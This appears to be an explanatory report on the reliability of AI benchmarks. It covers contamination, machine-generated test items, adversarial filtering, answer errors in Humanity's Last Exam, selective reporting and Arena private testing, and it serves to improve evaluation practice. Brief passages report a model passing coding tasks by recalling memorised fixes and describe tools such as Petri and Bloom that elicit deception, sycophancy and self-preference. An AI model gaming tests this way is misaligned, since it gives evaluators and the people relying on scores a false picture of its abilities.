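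Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, vary a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so a benchmark published in 2025 was available in time for training. It describes the training data as a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and mentions deduplication and filtering in general terms. The table of contents has no heading on contamination, but it lists an appendix with the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The blocklist presumably covers websites that the model could not open during the test.

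Five months earlier, contamination had been a major theme of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on that card, explains that Anthropic regarded some leakage as inevitable and chose its checks case by case. For SWE-bench, a Claude model compared each of the new model's answers with the original fix and scored how memorised the answer looked, from 0 to 1.

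OpenAI later updated the GPT-6 Astra card to list which alignment tests it had built after training, which in effect gave those tests a creation date. Other parts of the card are less detailed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that it had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test for false statements, not even the number of items.

### Why overlap measures miss paraphrases

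A search for matching words will miss a question that someone has rephrased. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much such a search misses. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its data, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would still teach a model how to solve it. The researchers used software that represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged samples of the closest pairs.

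Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in the training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, because they searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage. They then ran each pair of problem and duplicate through filters that developers have publicly described, including those for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

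The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data was public, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose developers publish nothing.

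To see how paraphrased test questions affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples each. In one version of the training data, 500 examples were reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Each of those questions had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP in real training data. These models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on that half of the test than models trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data.

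The effect may not generalize. In a separate experiment, reworked puzzles barely improved scores on ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes lowered them. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

Arguably, learning from a paraphrase isn't contamination at all. A person who has read many explanations of the household rules has learned the rules, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues prefer the term "train-test overlap" because overlap isn't always bad. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that if developers train models on every common task, it may not matter much whether the models can handle unfamiliar ones. This would be a good defence of the benefits chatbot if applicants asked the kinds of questions it had seen in training, but its 55% score on questions from the logs suggests that many of them don't.

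### SWE-bench Verified

Even a short provenance record would have shown that SWE-bench Verified was at risk of contamination. Its tasks came from public software projects, so the bug reports and fixes were online before the benchmark existed. A canary string in the benchmark's files would not have helped, because an AI developer could collect the same material directly from the projects.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a specific implementation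 that the problem description did not specify, and others checked for features that the description did not mention. The 59.4% applies only to this selected group and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI tested for contamination separately by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini recited both when given only one problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark is convincing, but OpenAI did not publish the number of problems affected or estimate how much exposure had raised any score.

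Contamination probably matters most on the flawed problems. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized this parameter from the software's release notes. A capable programmer who had never read the notes could have fixed the bug and still failed the tests. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore partly reflect better recall of the original projects.

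OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Memorised fixes remain a problem in other benchmarks. In its own benchmark, the software-security company Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always because it had memorised the published fix.

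### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Its creation date and publication history made it look safe from contamination, because the problems were new and unpublished. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored below 2%.

The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. By January 21, 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered the dispute, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologised.

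Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the launch of o3. Even then, Epoch did not disclose who owned the problems or had access to them. Epoch also conceded that its contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

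In replies to the LessWrong post, Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A comment quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, who thought o3's 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

With earlier disclosure, readers would have known at launch that OpenAI held the answers to the test it was reporting a score on, and that no outsider had yet checked the result on unseen problems. They could then have treated the 25% as provisional, though disclosure would not have settled whether the score was inflated. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But several people on LessWrong pointed out that a developer can keep a promise not to train on a test and still use it to choose between versions of a model. Doing this often enough can raise the score even if none of the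 problems enter the training data. Readers could see this risk only if the record stated who held the items and what they had agreed not to do with them.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public. Its current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. For a newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions and commits to offering it to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive access. On June 12, 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems in the original benchmark and removed 12, together 42% of the total, so readers also need to know which version a score refers to.

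### Comparing public questions with held-out ones

An auditor who cannot see the training data can still estimate the effect of contamination with a held-out set, which is a set of test items kept from both the public and the developer. The AAIMES Network recommends holding back part of every benchmark for this purpose. If the auditor splits a pool of questions at random, publishes one part, and later finds that a model does much better on that part, the most likely explanation is that the model saw the published questions in training.

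Comparing scores on old and new questions is weaker evidence of contamination when the new questions are written later, because they may be harder. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The drop may be due partly to contamination in the old version and partly to greater difficulty in the new one, and the two scores alone can't separate these effects.

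Suppose that the legal clinic writes new questions for the benefits auditor, on the same topics as the 400 public ones and just as difficult, and that the chatbot gets 80% of them right. Let c be the share of the public questions that leaked into its training data. If the chatbot always answers leaked questions correctly and gets 80% of the others right, its score on the public benchmark is:

0.95 = c + 0.80(1 − c)

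This gives c = 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%, or 300 of the 400 questions. Without the leak, the chatbot would have answered about 320 of the 400 correctly instead of 380. Its total would drop from 850 right answers to 790, and its overall score from 85% to 79%.

Small errors can change the estimate of c a lot. If the chatbot got only 95% of the leaked questions right, the same two scores would imply that every question had leaked. If the new questions were slightly harder than the old ones, fewer had leaked than the formula suggests. With 100 new questions, chance alone would give the 80% score a margin of error of about eight points, which puts c anywhere from 58% to 82%.

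The corrected overall score is more reliable because it depends on the chatbot's performance on the new questions, not on c. The same margin of error puts it between about 76% and 82%. It is also more useful to the official, because applicants are affected by how well the chatbot answers unfamiliar questions, not by how many old ones it had seen.

Even 79% may be too high. In the MuSR experiment, models trained on paraphrases of some questions also improved on questions held out from the same test. If exposure to the clinic's benchmark had added ten points to the chatbot's score on the clinic's new questions, its score on them without exposure would be 70%, and its overall score 75%. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing results with a different test on the same subject. The benefits auditor already has a rough version of such a test in the 200 questions from the logs,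 which came from applicants rather than the clinic.

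## How test items are written and filtered

The benefits chatbot scored 90% on the 400 questions that a language model wrote for the auditor and 55% on the 200 from the logs. Verbatim contamination cannot explain the 90%, but the way the auditor generated and filtered the questions may have made them easier than the ones applicants ask. These choices affect whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, called for better reporting on whether benchmarks do so.

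### From a description to a finished item

Researchers now use language models to write whole tests, with tools such as Anthropic's Petri and Bloom. Petri, released in October 2025, is for exploring a model's behaviour broadly. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Bloom, released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions.

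The process starts with a description of what to test, which Bloom stores in a "seed" file with any example conversations, the choice of models and other settings. A model expands the description, then invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Next, a model acts out each scenario with the system under test, playing the user and any software tools. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tell people to cite the seed when reporting results, because a different seed produces a different test. The benefits auditor's equivalent of the seed is the instruction to write questions from the agency's manual. If the manual doesn't cover relatives who earn cash from odd jobs, the model may never write a question about them.

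The same description can produce quite different items depending on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write prompts for a test of political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more prompts with a Democratic slant than any other model. Letting the writing model search the web made the prompts more neutral. The model that conducts the conversation also affects the results. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to become increasingly peppy and tested whether Bloom could distinguish it from the normal version. The two versions' average scores differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations and by about 6 when other models did.

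Evaluators then have to deal with repetition. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a 50-item test consists of ten scenarios in five versions each. If a system responds similarly to all five versions, the test provides little more information than ten items would, and the usual margin of error for 50 items is too narrow. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes another method, in which a model writes five candidates for each item and software keeps the one whose word frequencies differ most from those of earlier examples. Producing 500 items this way means rejecting about 2,000 drafts.

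People or another model then filter what is left. For Petri, Anthropic drops ideas for scenario instructions that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. It tries the remaining drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and rewrites any drafts that don't work as intended. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a library of 181 instructions, 70 of them new, but does not give the number of rejected drafts. It also warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could bring out each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". A deception score from Petri is therefore useful for comparing models but does not estimate how often a model deceives its users.

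If the same model writes and filters the items, it may miss its own mistakes. *C³PO* (2026), a test of models that handle text, images and sound, used a model from a different family for filtering. The filter repeated the checks made during writing. It scored each accepted item from 1 to 10 for difficulty and gave each rejected item a −1. Keeping the rejected items on file makes them easy to count later.

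Filtering can also happen after the test. In one experiment with Bloom, Gupta and colleagues took 150 conversations and removed those that the judge had rated as very unrealistic, invalid or obvious to the model as a test. This slightly raised the measured rate of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour itself. There are good reasons to remove such conversations, but evaluators who filter after the test can see how each removal changes the result, so they have to record when they filtered.

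Each item also needs a reference answer or a judge. Gupta and colleagues compared scores from Bloom's judges with their own for 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a correlation of 0.86. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four on average. Gupta and colleagues also warn that Bloom is less suited to questions with objectively right answers, because the judge may not have those answers. Most benefits questions have such answers.

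The model that wrote the benefits questions also wrote the reference answers, and a caseworker checked 100 of the 400. Even if the caseworker found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 3 in 100 by a common statistical rule of thumb, which would mean about nine wrong answers among the 300 unchecked ones. The record should therefore include both the number of answers checked and the number of mistakes found.

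A final reviewer reads the items in the form the system will receive them and approves the set. The table lists what a record must include at each step.

| Step | What the record must contain | Rejections to count |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the target | The full description, source documents and examples | Topics considered and dropped |
| Generation | Model and version, prompt, settings, tools and date | Whole batches discarded after a change of prompt |
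| Removal of duplicates | The method and the threshold for "too similar" | Duplicates removed |
| Filtering | Who or what filtered, by what rule, and whether before or after the test | Items removed under each rule |
| Labelling | Who wrote the answers, who checked them and how many | Answers corrected, and items dropped because nobody could settle the answer |
| Final review | Reviewers' expertise, time per item and instructions | Items removed, with reasons |

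### How machine-written items distort results

A model may do better on a test that it wrote itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair for a translation test. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the texts ranked the translations. Averaged over four languages translated into English, each model ranked its own translations first. Claude ranked its own translations 0.55 places higher than the other two models ranked them. The difference was 0.29 places for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini.

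This bias comes partly from the judging and partly from the texts. When independent software judged the translations, the advantage fell to 0.24 of a rank for GPT-4.1, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from its judging, while most of GPT-4.1's came from the texts it had written. An auditor who brings in an independent judge would remove a larger share of Claude's advantage than of GPT-4.1's.

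Xu and colleagues trace the bias in the texts mainly to a lack of variety. Their prompts asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but all three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's repeated the same phrases many times, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Choosing a more varied subset reduced the bias but did not remove it.

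The models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation too. For Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 when it wrote both, though the other two models' scores changed much less. This is a concern for the benefits audit because one model wrote both the questions and the answers, and it may have avoided questions it could not answer confidently.

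These effects are probably smaller for benefits questions in English. Xu and colleagues chose less common languages because the models were nearly perfect at common ones, and all three models are now old. But they found the same kind of bias in a test of open-ended chat, and *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias in model-written benchmarks. The benefits auditor used a model from a different developer to write the questions, which helps only if the chatbot runs on a model from a different family. Companies often build chatbots on other companies' models, so the record should name both the chatbot's underlying model and the model that wrote the questions.

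Even without favouritism, machine-written questions can be too easy or too hard. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared models' accuracy on generated and human-written questions and found a correlation of 0.74. In one case where a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the questions, the correlation was only 0.28, because every model got nearly all of them right.

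*YourBench* (2025) provides the best evidence for generated tests. It recreated seven subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from Wikipedia articles. Models' average scores on the original and the copy had a correlation of 0.96, and the models ranked in the same order on both. For individual subjects, however, the correlation was only 0.38, and the generated questions seemed harder than the originals. A test like this is good enough for an agency that wants to know which of several chatbots is best overall. But the official in charge of the benefits chatbot needs to know how often it is wrong, and a test can rank models correctly while giving a very inaccurate error rate.

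### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the items that one or more chosen models get wrong. Benchmark creators do it because a test that every model passes is no use for comparing models. But the resulting scores depend on which models they chose for the filtering.

Suppose an agency is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, and has 1,000 draft questions. Both chatbots get 700 right and both get 100 wrong. Only A gets another 100 right, and only B gets the remaining 100 right. Each chatbot scores 80%, and they are equally able. Of the 100 questions that both get wrong, 20 have a mistake in the reference answer, so a correct response is marked wrong.

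| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score | Share with a wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Those that A gets wrong | 200 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Those that both get wrong | 100 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If the agency filters the questions with A, B appears far better, though nothing about either chatbot has changed. In practice A would score a little above zero, because models don't give the same answer every time. Filtering with both chatbots treats them equally, but a third chatbot that is no better than either could then beat both. Each round of filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a good model's answers to those questions are nearly always marked wrong, so the questions stay in the test.

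*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering real tests could make them unfairly hard for models built on the same base model as the filter. On two of the tests, filtering also narrowed the models' scores to a range of about 35% to 45%, where a few items could change the ranking.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined multiple-choice law questions that models might solve from the answer options alone. The researchers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, got 52% of the same items right. GPT-5.6 is a much stronger model, so the gap doesn't measure unfairness between models of equal ability. But it shows that a label such as "filtered for guessable questions" is of little use unless the record names the filtering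 model.

The bias doesn't always appear. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used models from five families to build its questions and checked whether those families had an advantage. It compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside on 2,345 questions and attributed the differences to ability. With only three outside models, the check could easily have missed a modest bias, but few benchmark creators publish any check.

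Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent benchmark built by adversarial filtering. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their article in *Nature*, contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. The project logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went to human reviewers. These were narrowed to 6,000 candidates, then to a public set of 2,500 and a held-out set.

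Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) disclose more than most benchmark creators. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, they name the filtering models and the rule for rejecting a question. They also acknowledge in the *Nature* article that low scores are "partially by design". GPT-4o scored 2.7%, but it was one of the filtering models, so its score is a poor measure of how it would do on expert questions in general. They don't explain why about 7,000 of the 13,000 submissions did not become candidates, so readers can't tell how many had wrong answers and how many were merely too easy or badly worded.

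### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

That breakdown would have been useful, because many of the published answers turned out to be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had incorrect or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). In their revised preprint, Phan and colleagues report lower figures from their own checks, in which experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in the disputed subjects.

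For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models attempted it up to eight times so that the team could compare their answers with the official one. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because they depend on unstated assumptions or need a specialist.

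It would be a mistake to conclude that 1,143 questions had been giving false scores. Many had a faulty explanation but a correct answer, and evaluators mark only the answer. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions mattered. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the corrections, a gain of 9.95 points. On just the questions with a corrected problem or answer, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.04 points. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the share s of corrected questions follows from:

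38.04 × s = 9.95

This gives s = 26%, and the scores for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same figure. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a flaw that could affect marking. The number could be higher, since the uncertain questions may contain more errors. But the gains may be slightly inflated, because the team found suspect questions by checking where models disagreed with the official answer, which made it less likely to notice a wrong official answer that the models also gave.

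The corrections hardly changed the order of the seven models with published scores, so the original test worked reasonably well for ranking models. But GPT-5.2's score of 33% was off by about ten points as an estimate of the share of expert questions it could answer.

Careful readers of the documentation should have suspected a high error rate. Phan and colleagues state in their preprint that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for questions that require graduate-level expertise. Models also had to fail each question, which makes a high error rate more likely for the reason given in the example of chatbots A and B. Readers could not tell from these two facts how high the rate was. Someone had to recheck a sample of the answers to find out, and the benchmark's creators could have done so and published the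 result at launch.

### An item flow count

Reports of clinical trials usually include a participant flow diagram, which shows how many people the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, and how many they included in the final analysis. An auditor could report the same numbers for test items. Ghosh and colleagues' framework for evaluation reports already covers how test items are developed, and these numbers would take up only a few lines of a report.

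*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning in physics, comes close to this. The researchers started with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and dropped 50 that included images and 34 that did not require an exact answer. They read the remaining 144 and kept 79. They say that some of the 65 they rejected tested only recall and that others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue depended on a standard number of load cycles, for which engineers use both 1 million and 10 million. The researchers don't say how many questions they rejected for each reason. Those counts would have given readers another estimate of how many physics questions in the benchmark are flawed.

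For the benefits audit, the numbers in the provenance record would produce this count:

| | Public benchmark | Written by a language model | User logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,600 | 520 | 9,400 |
| Excluded before sampling | 80 on programmes that the state does not run | None | None |
| Not selected in the random draw | 1,120 | No draw | 9,140 |
| Excluded after drafting or sampling | None | 70 near-duplicates, 50 unclear | 45 without necessary facts, 15 with personal details |
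| Kept | 400 | 400 | 200 |

The official can see that the auditor rejected 23% of the machine-written drafts and 23% of the sampled log questions, and can ask about the largest exclusions. The 50 "unclear" drafts are worth asking about because real applicants are often unclear, and removing such drafts could help explain why the chatbot did so much better on the machine-written questions.

A flow count omits anything that happened before the point where the auditor chose to start counting. If the auditor had discarded two earlier batches because the questions seemed dull, the count could still start at 520. It also doesn't show which topics the model never wrote about, or whether the answers to the remaining questions contain errors.

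It also matters when the auditor excluded the items. Suppose the auditor ran the chatbot on all 450 non-duplicate drafts and decided that 50 were unclear only after seeing the chatbot fail them. The count would be the same, but the chatbot's score on the full set would have been 360 out of 450, or 80%, instead of 90%. Recording the date of each exclusion would help, as would keeping the rejected items so that someone else could judge whether those 50 drafts were really unclear.

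## Selective reporting of tests and results

Suppose the benefits auditor had drawn ten separate samples of questions from the June 2026 logs, tested the chatbot on each, and published only the sample with the highest score. Every entry in the provenance record could still be true, because the auditor did draw the published questions at random, caseworkers did write the reference answers, and the flow count for that sample would add up. But the record covers only the published test, so readers could not learn about the other nine from it. Disclosing a random sample of items from each reported test, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires, would not help, because those items also come from published tests. To detect this kind of cherry-picking, readers need a record of everything the auditor tried.

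### Choices that leave no trace

Besides picking tests, model versions and runs, evaluators can choose which settings to report and how to summarise the results. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) describes a comparison of methods for predicting which molecules bind to a protein, in which the top-ranked method depended on whether the mean or the median was used.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far such choices can move a result. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number influence a later estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models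 from different families that all showed anchoring and truthfully report a consistent finding, even though most of the other versions would contradict it.

Developers have a motive to select tests and results that favour them. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026), Abdu and Jacobs point out that the companies that create and sell AI also help to design and promote evaluations, which serve as both marketing and evidence for regulators. An auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again has a similar motive. People can also select results unintentionally, for example by checking the set-up for mistakes only when a score is disappointing.

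### How much the best of several attempts gains

Scores vary between samples by chance, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. If an auditor tests k independent samples and reports the best, the expected gain is approximately:

expected gain ≈ standard error × m(k)

Here m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 200 log questions and a true score of 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points.

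| Samples tried | m(k) | Expected gain (points) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 57.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 | 59.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 60.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.9 | 62.9% |

A score of 60.4% would not look suspicious and would raise the chatbot's overall score by only about one point, but it could still change a decision. If the agency required at least 60% on log questions, a chatbot with a true score of 55% would have about a 9% chance of passing on one sample, but roughly a three in five chance of passing at least once in ten samples.

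The auditor who ran ten samples would also be hiding useful evidence. The ten samples together contain 2,000 questions, and the average score on all of them would have a standard error of only 1.1 points. Reporting that average would give the official a much better estimate than a single honestly reported sample could.

Measurements on real data fit the formula well. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examined the effect of choosing the best random seed, the number that determines the random elements of a training run. It measured results in AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of 10 seeds added 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 added 0.026. The second gain is about 1.6 times the first, as the formula predicts. This kind of gain shrinks as tests get larger. With 5,000 log questions, the best of ten samples would gain only about one point.

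A larger test does not protect against selective reporting when the results to choose from really differ. The benefits auditor could raise the headline score from 85% to 95% by reporting only the public benchmark, without repeating any tests.

### Choosing the datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can affect a ranking. They tested 13 methods for forecasting sales, traffic and similar data on 13 common datasets, then looked for the selections that made each method look best. With three datasets, 7 of the 13 methods could come first. With four, a typical number for papers in the field, 6 could come first and 10 could reach the top three. With six, it was harder to present a method as the best, but 10 could still reach the top three. One method, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending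 on the dataset.

Selective reporting can make even a worthless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes one that deletes the first quarter of every data series before comparing them. It beat the standard method on all 20 datasets its inventors chose to report, but did poorly on the archive as a whole. The paper adds that an outsider usually can't tell whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

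These studies show what a selective researcher could get away with, which may be much worse than what AI developers actually do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of selection by comparing estimates of models' general ability from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with estimates from ten on which they had not. The comparison gave no statistically significant evidence that developers had reported scores strategically or optimised their models for the benchmarks. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of so few benchmarks could miss a modest effect. The paper also counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had published one score on it, so other developers could have withheld poor results on those nine benchmarks.

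### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators use the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model before release and could publish only the best score. Among models tested between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

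Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they don't know how much any developer gained. They estimated the possible advantage by submitting models themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

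LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They argued that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. They estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. They also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. But a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores still benefits from the noise.

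The formula for the best of k samples helps explain why the estimates differ so much. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies about 5 points. LMArena's figure appears to cover luck alone, whereas the simulation also allows the versions to differ in quality. If a developer picks a better version, part of the gain is real, and LMArena argued that helping developers find their best models is good. Suppose ten versions of the benefits chatbot had true scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the standard error of the test. The best-scoring version would beat the average by about 7.6 points, and half of that would be a real improvement.

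Users benefit from the improvement only if the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the public version to the site.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was an "unstated policy". LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy in March 2024 that described anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results shared privately. But LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

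Some of the rules have since changed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model collects enough new votes. If a model joins the leaderboard before its public release, Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many versions a developer can test privately, such as three at a time.

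Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, because those votes were not used to choose the version. But readers still cannot learn from them how many versions the developer tried or how the others performed. Arena may also have a commercial reason to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

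### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated test plan before anyone knows the results. If the benefits auditor had registered a plan to draw one sample of 260 questions, readers could have compared the report with the plan. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents that covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding responses and the main measure of success. Researchers using it would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

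Other fields have used preregistration for years. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, opened in 2000 and has over half a million entries. Psychologists adopted the practice later, after a 2015 project repeated a set of studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting, although more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister. According to Vaccaro, norms for disclosing such choices are still underdeveloped in AI research.

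Some AI researchers preregister their studies thoroughly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its full specification before collecting any of the main data and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file. Editing the file changes its fingerprint, so readers can check that the plan stayed the same. If the researchers change the plan, they publish a new version and flag the deviation in the results.

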